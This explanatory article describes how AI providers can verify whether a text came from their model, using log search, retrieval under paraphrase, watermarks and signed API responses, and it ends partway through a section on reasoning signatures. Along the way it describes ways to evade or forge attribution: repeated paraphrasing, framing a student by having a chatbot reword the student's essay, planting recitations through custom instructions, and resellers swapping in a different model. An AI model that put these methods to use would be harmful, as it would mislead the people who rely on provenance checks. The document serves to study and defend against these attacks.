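# How AI providers can prove or disprove that a text came from their model

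## What the claim "this text came from our model" can mean

The provenance of a text is its origin and the evidence for it. Language models now write so fluently that readers can rarely establish provenance by reading alone. Most public discussion concerns whether a human or a machine wrote a text. A narrower dispute arises when someone attributes a text to one company's model, for example in a post or a court filing, and that company, the provider, has to confirm or deny it. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, call this the stricter problem because the provider must distinguish its model's text from both human writing and the output of every other model.

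To establish whether a text came from their model, providers can search their stored outputs, sign each response with a cryptographic key, hide a statistical pattern (a watermark) in the model's word choices, or attach signed information about origin to a file. These methods do not all prove the same thing, so it helps to define the claim first.

Suppose someone posts a 300-word passage online and writes that the provider's chatbot produced it on a given day. Models measure length in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, so the passage runs to about 400 tokens. Such posts are familiar. In March 2026 a screenshot spread on X in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude, asked for its "darkest secret", replied that less compliant versions of itself are "killed", as NDTV reported in *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me*. Faced with a passage like that, a provider might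 try to establish any of four things:

1. The model output this exact text.
2. The model output something close to it, and somebody changed the wording afterwards.
3. The model processed the text at some point, for instance by correcting its spelling or translating it.
4. The model had no part in it.

One X account shows how easily these meanings can be confused. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), a short case study, describes a viral post from the account that looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose credits for the company's GPT-4o model had run out. OpenAI found that the message could not have come from its models, because the code in it was invalid and the model's name was wrong. Earlier posts by the same account did come from OpenAI's models, but one of them contained an ableist insult that the model had not generated and that somebody apparently added before posting. Calling that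 post "close to our output" would be accurate but misleading, because the model did not write the part most likely to get the provider into trouble.

A watermark can also appear on text that a model only processed. Anthropic now embeds watermarks in the text its newer models generate, and its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, warns that a detected mark means only that Claude may have generated or processed the content. If a novelist has Claude proofread a chapter, the chapter may come back marked, and a reader who takes the mark as proof of authorship will wrongly conclude that Claude wrote it. The mark may not even be legally required. In its July guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) exempts grammar correction and AI translation from the duty to mark, but not summaries or substantial paraphrases.

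### Inventing, denying and disguising

Honest mistakes would be manageable. People who want the wrong answer are harder to deal with, and they can try to get it in three ways. They can invent an output, as the hoaxer did. They can deny a real one, for example when a student hands in a chatbot's essay or a provider's chatbot has given dangerous advice. (A method that relies entirely on the provider's word can't counter the provider's own denial.) They can also disguise a real output by rewriting it until nothing ties it to its source.

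Researchers can train classifiers to guess from a text's style which model wrote it, and these can be very accurate on unaltered output. But experiments on machine-written summaries in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) indicate that this does not guarantee much accuracy on text that someone has rewritten to fool the classifier.

More generally, the words of a text cannot identify its origin if the same words could have come from more than one source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model reading a conversation that includes messages from a software tool and from a user, who may type something that looks just like the tool's report. Likewise, a person could have typed the posted passage, or any other 300 words that a chatbot can output. A tag settles the matter if it is computed with a key that the writer does not have and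 is checked outside the text, since the chance of hitting on a valid tag by luck is negligible.

### Chance, hashes and keys

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. After "She put the kettle on the", for example, "stove" might have a probability of 70 percent and "table" 5 percent. The software adds the drawn token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the text ends. Nobody can read off such probabilities for a human author, and Song and Shahabi point out that a model's way of writing is unusual because the probabilities are explicit and fixed by the preceding text, and only the draw is random.

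The probability of a whole response $u$ of $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

$$P(u \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} Q(u_j \mid x\,u_1 \cdots u_{j-1})$$

where $Q$ is the model's probability for the next token. Suppose every token of the 400-token passage had a probability of one half. The whole would then have a probability of $2^{-400}$, or about $10^{-120}$, and no one would ever obtain the same passage twice by luck. Now suppose that every token had a probability of 0.999. The same product comes to about 0.67, and most people who sent that prompt would get the identical text.

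Passages vary in how much choice they leave a model. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) contrasts a children's story, which a model can write in countless ways, with correct computer code, which leaves it fewer options, and with the Declaration of Independence, which has only one correct wording. A watermark needs this choice because its pattern is made up of the model's choices, and any inference from a match between two texts needs it too.

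A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash. A provider can record or publish the hash of a response as a fingerprint without revealing the response, although anyone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it.

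The simpler of two key arrangements uses one secret key both to make a tag for a message and to check it, so anyone who can check tags can also fake them. The provider therefore has to keep the key to itself, and everyone else has to trust what the provider reports. With a digital signature, the provider signs with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

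A valid signature shows only that the holder of the secret key signed those exact characters, and a dishonest provider could sign text that no model produced. Any edit also breaks the signature, so it would no longer verify if the poster of our passage changed a single quotation mark. Song and Shahabi regard this fragility as a central obstacle to building watermarks on top of signatures.

### False positives and base rates

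Statistical tests, such as watermark detection, can give wrong results by chance. The false positive rate is the share of texts not from the model that a test wrongly attributes to it. The probability that a flagged text came from the model also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that came from the model. People often mistakenly read a 1 percent false positive rate as "99 percent sure" because they ignore the base rate.

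Take 10,000 disputed passages of which 100 are the model's. A test that catches 90 of the 100, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, will also flag 99 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 189 flagged passages are then genuine, fewer than half. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$P(\text{from the model} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

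If $f$ drops to one in a million, the expected number of false flags in the example falls from 99 to about 0.01, and a flag becomes strong evidence. Srinivasan thinks even an $f$ of 1 percent is unlikely to be good enough for uses such as spam filtering or education.

For watermarks, the quoted rate also normally assumes that the text was written independently of the watermark key. Song and Shahabi find this assumption too narrow, since hardly anyone can now avoid all contact with the output of watermarked models. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) raises the same concern, that wholly human writing may inadvertently come to correlate with a key as watermarked text spreads. A rate of one in a million covers only accidental matches, not deliberate forgery.

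### The complete ledger

To say when a test errs, one needs to know what the right answer would have been. Song and Shahabi supply a standard for this. They imagine a ledger, an append-only record of every prompt $x$ that users sent and every response $u$ that the model returned:

$$\Pi = \big((x^{(1)}, u^{(1)}),\ (x^{(2)}, u^{(2)}),\ \dots\big)$$

Given this ledger and an explicit rule for what counts, one can look up whether a text is attributable to the provider, with no probability involved. The strict version requires the text to be an unbroken stretch of a single response, so a passage spliced together from two conversations fails even if each half is genuine. The tolerant version accepts any text within a set distance of an attributable stretch, under a chosen measure of distance. The standard example counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. A false positive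 is then a text beyond the limit that a test accepts, and a false negative is a text within the limit that the test rejects. The ledger does not determine what the limit should be. The 2024 post with the added insult would have passed under any reasonable limit on the number of changed words.

The answer also depends on when the ledger is checked. Entries are added but never removed, so a text absent on Monday may be present by Friday. In the running example, if the matching entry is later than the post, somebody may have fed the published passage to the chatbot.

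The full ledger is useful as a standard of comparison, but Song and Shahabi do not propose that providers build it. It would be a liability if it leaked and a burden under European data protection law. It would also conflict with services that promise business customers to store nothing, and public checking would require sharing the whole record continuously. A provider's actual logs are a partial ledger, and a watermark is meant to give the same verdicts as the full ledger using a key chosen in advance, without storing any conversations.

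Even a perfect ledger needs a rule about what to ignore. "I hope this helps" must occur in any large provider's ledger an enormous number of times, and it occurs in a great many human emails too. Finding it in the record tells us nothing about who wrote a particular email. Song and Shahabi handle this with a condition they call soundness: any string fixed before the ledger begins must have only a negligible chance of ever counting as the provider's, even if someone prompts the model on purpose to plant it there. Since one could list all common phrases beforehand, they drop out. In practice the condition means refusing to attribute a stretch of text that the model was likely to produce given what came before it. A sound rule also has the attractive consequence that two companies running the same model would own practically no text in common. (A rule that attributes nothing to anybody is sound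 as well, so soundness cannot be the only requirement.)

This is the right condition for ownership, which is what Song and Shahabi have in mind, but it fits complaints less well. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you can take both." The sentence belongs to nobody, so a sound rule will not attribute it to any provider. But it may matter a great deal whether the model gave that answer to that user on that day, and the raw conversation record would show this. So a short text can come from a provider's model even if its wording is too common to identify that provider.

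### Echoed text

A user could write a 300-word passage, paste it into a chatbot and ask the model to repeat it word for word. If the model complies, the user can post the result and claim that the chatbot wrote it. The provider will find the exact passage in its log of outputs under the right date. That record is accurate, but it seems to imply that the model wrote the passage, which is false.

Echoed text is text the model output only because a user supplied it and asked for it back. In Song and Shahabi's version, the prompt begins "copy:", and anyone could use it to get a whole page of *The Hobbit* recorded in the ledger. Their soundness condition excludes echoed text for the same reason it excludes stock phrases: given the prompt, each token was nearly certain, as in the 0.999 case above. Without the prompt, the same passage looks like a one-in-$10^{120}$ event that could only have come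 from this model, so a provider who keeps responses but discards prompts cannot reliably spot an echo. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to mark likewise does not cover output that merely reproduces existing content.

There is no sharp line between echoing a user's text and ordinary use. A user can ask for a passage back with two commas corrected, dictate it a sentence at a time over a long conversation, or have the model play a character whose lines the user has mostly written. At some point between echoing and ordinary use the model does become the author, but cryptography can't determine where. Someone has to read the whole conversation to judge that, and a screenshot of one question and one reply isn't enough.

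### Four questions for every method

Srinivasan's survey of detection tools rates them on about ten criteria, four of which matter most when a provider has to say whether a particular text came from its model.

Someone may be able to forge the evidence that a text came from a model. For a provider accused of producing a text, this is the most important concern, because a forged watermark would make the provider's own detector support a false accusation. Srinivasan, writing in 2024, thought evasion was the more typical attack and was unsure how much forgery would matter. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* aims for a test that passes only text close to something the model produced.

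The ledger would let a provider answer nearly every question here, but it would reduce users' privacy because the provider would have to keep everything they ever typed.

If only the provider can run the test, outsiders cannot check the result and have only an interested party's word for it, however sound the mathematics.

A provider's ledger does not include text that people generate on their own computers with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Srinivasan notes that once a model is released this way, its developer no longer sees or controls what it generates.

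## Searching the provider's own logs

The most direct way to check whether a 300-word passage came from a provider's model is to search the provider's stored responses for it. This requires no change to the model, and it works even on responses sent without a watermark or signature. Search engines can routinely find a few hundred words among billions of responses. Deciding what counts as a match and knowing which responses are missing from the log are harder.

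### From exact copies to similar meaning

The provider first normalises the passage, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as formatting. A chatbot typically puts asterisks around a word to make it bold, but the app shows the bold word without them, so copied text may differ from the text on the server. Word processors also curl quotation marks, and email programs add line breaks. The provider has to normalise the logged responses in exactly the same way as the passage.

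The provider then hashes the whole normalised passage and looks for that hash in a list with one hash per response. This takes a fraction of a second, and a match means the two normalised texts are identical. But the lookup fails if the poster left out the chatbot's closing sentence.

To find excerpts, the provider hashes every sequence of, say, ten tokens in both the logged responses and the passage. Matching hashes identify the right response even if the poster cut the beginning or added a paragraph. The provider has to ignore matches on stock phrases. Someone would have to change every tenth token to avoid any match, or 40 of the 400 in our passage.

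Another model can easily make that many changes by rewording the passage. As a defence, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers search their logs for texts with similar content. They tried two ways of measuring similarity. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a stored text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The alternative is an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $\mathbf{y}'$ is the vector of the disputed passage and $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_N$ are those of the logged responses, the score is the cosine of the angle to the nearest one:

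$$\text{score} = \max_{i} \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

The provider reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold $T$. An unaltered copy scores 1. With the encoder that Krishna and colleagues used, two human translations of the same paragraph from a novel scored 0.76 on average, and two random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09.

Lowering the threshold $T$ catches more heavily rewritten text but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a stored response. Krishna and colleagues think it would be hard to derive the right value from theory, as one can for watermarks, so the provider has to run human-written texts through the search and raise $T$ until few enough of them match. The search also returns the stored response, while a watermark detector returns only a score, so a person can compare the two texts before the provider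 accuses anyone.

### The size of the index

A provider that sends a billion responses a day, averaging 500 tokens each, and stores each token in 4 bytes would accumulate 2 terabytes (TB) of text a day, or about 730 TB a year. Krishna and colleagues estimated 5 TB a month for ChatGPT in 2023, based on two billion monthly visits, and put Google's search index at over 100,000 TB. Storage is therefore not a major obstacle, though the amount needed depends on what the provider wants to find.

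| Stored for each response | Volume per day | What a search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2 TB | Anything, once the provider has indexed it |
| One 32-byte hash | 32 GB | Identical responses only |
| An 8-byte hash at every token position | 4 TB | Excerpts of ten tokens or more |
| About 4 percent of those hashes | 0.16 TB | Excerpts of 58 tokens or more |
| One vector of 768 four-byte numbers | 3 TB | Reworded versions, with some errors |

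The 4 percent comes from winnowing, a technique from plagiarism detection. The program slides a 49-hash window over the sequence and keeps only the smallest hash in each window. Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so on average it keeps 2 in 50. The choice depends only on the hashes inside the window, so if the passage and a logged response share 49 consecutive hashes, the program keeps the same one from both. Each hash covers ten tokens and starts one token after the previous hash, so 49 consecutive hashes span 58 tokens, or a little over 40 English words.

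Our passage would yield about 16 hashes to look up. An 8-byte hash can take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ values, and a year of winnowed logs would contain about $7 \times 10^{12}$ hashes. The chance that any of the 16 matches an unrelated entry is about one in 150,000, and two such matches in the same response are practically impossible.

### Testing the search on reworded text

Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs and lets the user set how many words to change and how much to reorder. They had it reword 300-token texts from GPT2-XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 once each, then searched for the reworded versions in databases that contained the originals. The smallest database held 3,000 responses from one model. Another held 9,000, with all three models' answers to the same prompts, which makes the right one harder to find. The largest of these first databases held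 46,000, most of them responses that ChatGPT users had shared. Throughout, they set the threshold for a match so that 1 percent of human-written texts would pass it.

The search found every unaltered text. For the most heavily reworded long answers to everyday questions, BM25 found 94 to 98 percent in all three databases, while the watermark was still detectable in only 51 to 56 percent. BM25 did better than the encoder in most tests, probably because even heavy rewording keeps many of the rarer words.

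The search did much worse when GPT-3.5 continued Wikipedia passages and DIPPER heavily reworded the results. BM25 found 37 percent of these texts and the encoder about 50 percent. BM25's rate was the same with 3,000 responses in the database as with 9,000, so the size of the database was not the cause. GPT-3.5 may have memorized so much of Wikipedia that its continuations resemble the real articles. The real articles would then score high too, and the threshold would have to be higher to avoid flagging them.

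A provider's database is far larger than 46,000 responses. For a bigger test, Krishna and colleagues used two sets of 15 million texts, one from a model trained to continue books and the other from a model trained to continue Wikipedia articles, and reworded 2,000 of them. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the detection rate fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent on books and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent on Wikipedia. Detection rates fall because a larger database is more likely to contain something close to any given human text. The provider must then raise the threshold to keep false positives at 1 percent, and some reworded texts no longer reach it.

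At a billion responses a day, a provider's model produces 15 million in about 22 minutes. If the Wikipedia rate kept falling at the same pace each time the database grew fifteenfold, it would be around 65 percent for a single day's log. This is a crude extrapolation, and Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that long texts rarely coincide by chance, that BM25 is a basic search method and better ones exist, and that an unaltered copy always matches however large the database is. They also propose limiting the search by date, which would suit our passage because the post names a day. Searching 15 million texts took a second on their 14-core computer, so searching a full day's log would take a little over a minute.

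Only a provider could easily run the test at full scale. Krishna and colleagues estimated that buying a billion ChatGPT responses for it would cost a million dollars. Three years later, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, still listed their method as the only established one for logging. Matching by meaning alone can be hard, as a recent competition showed. The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes a task in which teams had to find passages that an AI model had reworded from a source document. All the teams compared vectors, and most scored below 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even paragraphs with no plagiarism were fairly similar to the source, presumably because they covered the same subject. The organisers could not tell whether the low scores came from the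 harder task or the simple methods.

Short texts are also harder to find. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of reworded texts when the query was 20 tokens long, and its performance levelled off from about 50 tokens. Puccetti gives a similar minimum, 30 to 50 words, for most marking and detection methods. Our passage is well above that, but a reply such as "Yes, you can take both" is too short to find by searching for its text. To find it, the provider needs the user's account and the approximate time, and can then open the conversation.

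The provider should look for shared runs of text before it turns to similarity, because a similarity search can miss excerpts. In a database of 2 million responses, BM25 found 86 percent of unaltered half-responses at the same 1 percent threshold. A winnowed index would have found all of them, since half of a 300-token response is 150 tokens. When DIPPER had also reworded the text, the rate for half-responses and mixtures of two responses fell to between 56 and 73 percent.

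### Rewording again and again

DIPPER had reworded each text only once. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, ran each text through DIPPER up to five times. They stored 1,000 passages from a language model, each about 300 tokens long, and tried to match the reworded versions to the stored originals. The search matched almost all of them after one round but fewer than 60 percent after five. Human raters gave 70 percent of the rewordings one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for preserving the content.

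*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey from later in 2023, reports a larger loss, a 75 percent drop in accuracy after five rounds at a fixed text length. It credits this result to Sadasivan and colleagues, but their own paper now gives the smaller figure, which is safer to rely on.

It is debatable whether a missed match is an error. The survey's results don't show whether the rewording had changed the meaning or the search had overlooked a text that still meant the same. Krishna and colleagues concede that a reworded text no longer really comes from the original model, since another model chose the words. A provider that finds no match for a text reworded five times can truthfully say that its model did not write this wording, but not that its model had no part in the text.

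### Responses that are missing from the log

So far we have assumed that the original response is in the database, but the provider may have deleted it or never kept it. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI stored ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days even if the user had opted out of keeping a history. Under a rule like that, if someone posts our passage six weeks after the conversation and says it came from the model, the claim may be true even though the record no longer exists. Records may also be missing because a contract bars the provider from storing conversations or because a user asked for their data to be erased.

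Suppose that 70 percent of the responses from the day in question are still in the log, and that before the search the claim seemed as likely to be true as false. If the provider finds no trace of the passage, the probability that it is genuine falls from 50 to 23 percent:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.23$$

This assumes that responses go missing at random, but the person with most reason to hide an output can often delete it. A student who has copied an essay from a chatbot can erase the conversation, and a hoaxer can always claim that a missing conversation was deleted. A provider could keep the hashes after deleting the text and still detect exact copies and excerpts. Puccetti considers stored fingerprints free of the privacy problems of stored text, although someone could still guess a text and check whether its hash matches.

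Some responses aren't in the provider's own logs, because AI companies also sell their models through cloud services, where the cloud company may run the model and keep the records. For example, Microsoft's Azure offers OpenAI's models, and OpenAI refers customers to Microsoft for information about which Azure outputs carry a watermark. A provider that searches only its own servers could therefore honestly report finding nothing even though its model wrote the passage.

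Most of the search methods fail on translated text, even though the original is still in the log. If the chatbot wrote the passage in English and someone posted it in Spanish, the two texts share no runs of tokens and hardly any words, so hashes and BM25 both fail. An encoder trained on several languages might still find the original. The provider could also translate the post back into English and search for that, but it should expect lower detection rates because the back-translation will be a reworded version of the original.

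### Matches that prove too little

The log can also contain text that the model did not compose, such as text it repeated from a user's prompt. Similarity search makes this easier to abuse. Sadasivan and colleagues imagine a teacher who wants to falsely accuse a student. The teacher asks the chatbot to reword the student's essay, and the provider's servers store the result. The search then flags the student's essay as the model's because it is similar to the logged response. This attack worked every time in their experiment and required no access to the database.

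The date of the log entry can expose the teacher, but not someone who writes a passage, has the chatbot reword it and only then publishes the original. Catching that person requires the prompt, which the provider may not have. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted for the EU by working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, makes logging optional for the companies that sign it. Those that log for this purpose must store only outputs, let users control what is stored and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. These limits are sensible for privacy, but without prompts the provider will struggle to tell when an output echoes text the user supplied.

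Prompts also help when someone has the chatbot write a long text in pieces, each too short to find on its own, and sends back the text so far with every request. Krishna and colleagues therefore search prompts and responses joined together.

Models sometimes recite famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider also search the training data, and treat a text that appears in both the logs and the training data as a recitation.

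### Who can search today

No provider appears to offer the public a search of its text logs. OpenAI has a page where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF, but the page only looks for signals inside the file. OpenAI's text detector looks for a watermark, and only approved institutions can use it. OpenAI's developer guide shows that a successful image check can return the issuer, model and time of generation, but the software reads these from the file's metadata.

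Providers have good reason not to make their logs publicly searchable, because a stranger could test whether anybody's private conversation contained a particular sentence. Krishna and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted users, such as teachers, and answering only yes or no. That would limit how much private information leaks, but it would also prevent the user from comparing the submitted text with the logged one, which is the best protection against a false match. Schools may be able to avoid the problem. Puccetti expects them to adopt self-contained chatbots whose logs teachers can read, so a search would cover one class instead of a billion responses.

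Providers can search their logs by text internally, and investigators have asked them to. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, describes the first known US federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, from an investigation of child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspected administrator had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. According to *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence*, an article in the legal trade press, the warrant required OpenAI to search by prompt to find the unknown user. In its policy for law enforcement, OpenAI (2025) normally asks for enough information to identify the account unambiguously, and for the relevant time period.

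Companies have gone further with pictures and sound. For its video generator Sora, which it closed in April 2026, OpenAI had internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to the product "with high accuracy", according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The public could not use these tools either. They are the closest counterpart to log lookup for text, but the technique differs. A provider can extract characteristic features from each image or audio file and store only those, as a fingerprint. Puccetti notes that such features are hard to find in a text. But text is small enough to store whole, so the *Code of Practice* suggests direct logging for text and fingerprints for audio and images.

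### Shared-conversation links

Many chat apps let users publish a conversation at a web link. The page is on the provider's site and shows the exchange as the provider's servers recorded it, which in effect makes that log entry public. If the person who posted our passage adds such a link, nobody needs to search the logs. Readers should open the link themselves and check the address, since a screenshot of a shared page is as easy to fake as any other.

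A shared page usually shows less than the provider's own record. It is a snapshot that omits later messages and any replies the user discarded, so someone can ask the chatbot the same question 20 times and share only the most embarrassing answer. ChatGPT's shared pages also omit the user's custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. A user could put a 300-word passage into those instructions and direct the chatbot to recite it whenever a certain question comes up. Readers of the shared page would see an innocent question followed by the passage, on the provider's genuine site, and only someone with access to the full record could see where the words came from.

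Users can also withdraw a link, which takes the page down, although the provider may still have the conversation. Anyone who wants to rely on a shared page should therefore save it to an independent web archive while it is still up.

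## Signing each response as it is sent

A log search works only if the provider has kept the record and is willing to look. If the provider signs every response when it sends it, the user can keep the signed response as evidence. Anyone can then use the provider's public key to check the signature, even after the provider has deleted the conversation. Signing mainly helps people who want to show that a text came from the provider's model, because a student who hands in a chatbot's essay will leave the signature out.

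### When users don't know which model answered

Programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI, Google and others sell this access directly, but not in every country. Resellers fill the gap with services that offer well-known models through undocumented routes, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They examined the code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API used at least one shadow API. They then traced the shadow APIs' web addresses to other projects and found 17 services in use across 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

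Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth, with eight models each. A fingerprinting tool sent questions to each of the 24 combinations and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 cases (45.83 percent), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In tests where the true model was known, the tool wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of swaps, so false alarms would explain less than one of the 11 mismatches. In four of the mismatches, though, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof, and do not extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

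Even the right model may perform worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services but answered only about 37 percent of questions correctly on a medical benchmark, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's own API. The resellers may have cut the model's reasoning to save money.

Suppose a researcher gets our 300-word passage from one of these services and posts it as GPT-5's work. OpenAI could search its logs, find nothing and truthfully deny the claim, even though the researcher had posted it in good faith. If OpenAI signed its responses, the researcher could have noticed the missing signature before posting.

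### From request to signature

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add signatures to existing APIs. These APIs exchange requests and responses in JSON, a text format made up of named fields such as "model" and "messages". A signed exchange works as follows:

1. The user's program adds a field to the request that asks for a signature. The field can include a nonce, which is a random string that the program uses only once. The program can also insist on a signature, so that a server unable to provide one returns an error instead of an unsigned answer.
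2. The server converts the request to a canonical form. The same JSON can list its fields in a different order, contain extra spaces or write 1 as 1.0, and each variation would change the hash. The canonical form allows only one way of writing it.
3. The server hashes the canonical request together with the nonce.
4. When the response is complete, the server converts that to canonical form and hashes it too.
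5. The server signs a short record that contains both hashes, the nonce and the name of the issuer, and adds the record to the response.
6. The provider publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its website.

Steps 3 and 4 compute

$$r = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{tag}_1 \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(\text{request}, \text{nonce})), \qquad o = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{tag}_2 \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(\text{response}))$$

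where $\|$ joins two strings. The tags are fixed labels that stop anyone from passing off the hash of a request as the hash of a response.

To verify the exchange, the user's program removes the signed record from the response, recomputes both hashes from its own copies and compares them with those in the record. It then fetches the public key and checks the signature. It also has to decide whose keys to trust, since anyone can publish a key on their own website. In Guan's prototype the whole check took about half a millisecond, but the prototype ran on a single machine with a simulated provider instead of a language model.

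Companies that pass requests along often alter them, for example by adding a tracking number. AEX therefore lets the user choose whether the hash covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. Readers need to know which option the poster chose, because a signature that covers only the model's name does not tie the answer to any question.

Nobody could check such a signature from our 300 words alone, because the hash covers the complete response, including details such as its ID number and token count. Copying text out of a chat window loses those details, so a chat app would need a button that exports the response with its signed record. The poster could leave out the request to keep the question private, but a short question is easy to guess. Guan's sample record includes the nonce, so anyone who has the record can hash likely questions until one matches.

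### Streamed responses

Chat apps usually show a response while the model is still writing it. The server sends it in small chunks, which often contain a single token. A signature on each chunk would mean hundreds of signatures per response, so AEX uses a hash chain and signs only its final value:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(i \,\|\, \text{chunk}_i), \qquad k_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(k_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i)$$

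The starting value $k_0$ comes from the hash of the request, which ties the stream to the question. (The formulas omit the tags.) If someone between the server and the user deletes the word "not" from chunk 57, $h_{57}$ changes, and so does every later value of $k$, including the one the server signed. Swapping two chunks also changes the result, because each hash includes the chunk's number.

The last chunk carries the signature, so if someone cuts the stream short, the user's program reports that the response is incomplete. The server can also sign intermediate values of the chain, called checkpoints, so that a user whose connection drops can still prove that the text up to the last checkpoint they received came from the provider.

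### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the issuer signed this output as the response to this request. Nobody can realistically forge a signature for another text without the secret key, so the false positive rate is practically zero. The false negative rate can be very high, because a genuine passage fails the check if anyone has changed a single character or lost the signed record.

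A signature does not prove which model ran. A provider could run a cheap model and sign the name of an expensive one, and users would have to detect the swap from the answers. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, software-only tests for this are unreliable, because tests that compare texts need many queries and miss subtle swaps, and normal variation in the computation can mislead tests that compare token probabilities.

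A signature also doesn't prove that the model saw only the user's request. The signed request may leave out instructions that the provider added. It may also leave out the user's custom instructions, as ChatGPT's shared pages do.

The signature is equally valid on text that the user asked the model to repeat. If the poster publishes the request, readers can check whether it contains the passage. Most chat APIs require the earlier messages with each new request, so a passage that the user dictated over several turns would also appear there, provided the hash covers the message field. If the poster withholds the request, readers should not treat the signature as evidence that the model composed the text.

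### Quoting a single sentence

People often quote one sentence from a response and want to keep the rest private. AEX signs a hash of the complete response, so a reader who has only that sentence cannot recompute the hash.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this. Suppose the response has 16 sentences, $s_1$ to $s_{16}$. The provider picks a random string $t_i$, called a salt, for each sentence and hashes the two together:

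$$L_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(0 \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, s_i)$$

The provider then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, with a 1 in front instead of a 0 so that nobody can pass off a pair as a sentence. This turns 16 hashes into 8, then 4, then 2, then a single hash called the root. The provider signs the root together with the number of sentences, and sends the user the signature and the salts. The whole tree takes 31 hash computations, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model.

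To prove sentence 5, the user publishes the sentence, its salt, the signature and four hashes:

| Step | The reader combines | With the published hash of | To get the hash of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence 5 | Sentence 6 | Sentences 5 and 6 |
| 2 | Sentences 5 and 6 | Sentences 7 and 8 | Sentences 5 to 8 |
| 3 | Sentences 5 to 8 | Sentences 1 to 4 | Sentences 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Sentences 1 to 8 | Sentences 9 to 16 | All 16 sentences (the root) |

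The reader then checks the provider's signature on the root. The four hashes take 128 bytes, and a response of 1,000 sentences would need only ten hashes.

The salts keep the other sentences private. The user has published the hash of sentence 6, and without a salt, anyone who suspected that the sentence was "Yes, you can take both" could hash that guess and compare. AEX's hash chain has this weakness. A user could prove one chunk of a streamed response by publishing the chain value before it and the hashes of all later chunks, but this could take almost 400 hashes for our passage, and a reader could identify each hidden token by trying every token in the vocabulary.

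The provider has to tell the user where it divided the text, because a program that splits sentences at full stops may wrongly split "Dr. Smith". A genuine sentence can also mislead out of context. If sentence 4 is "Here is the false claim in full" and sentence 5 is the claim, a proof of sentence 5 alone will make it look as if the model believed the claim. But the proof also shows that the sentence is the fifth of 16, so readers can ask for the others.

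### Signatures that only the provider can check

Anthropic and Google already attach what they call signatures to their models' reasoning. Claude usually works through a problem before it answers, and according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API returns a block whose signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the block back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts the reasoning so that Claude can continue from it. AWS, which sells access to Claude through its Bedrock cloud service, explains in *Thinking encryption* that the field is also used to verify that Claude generated the block.

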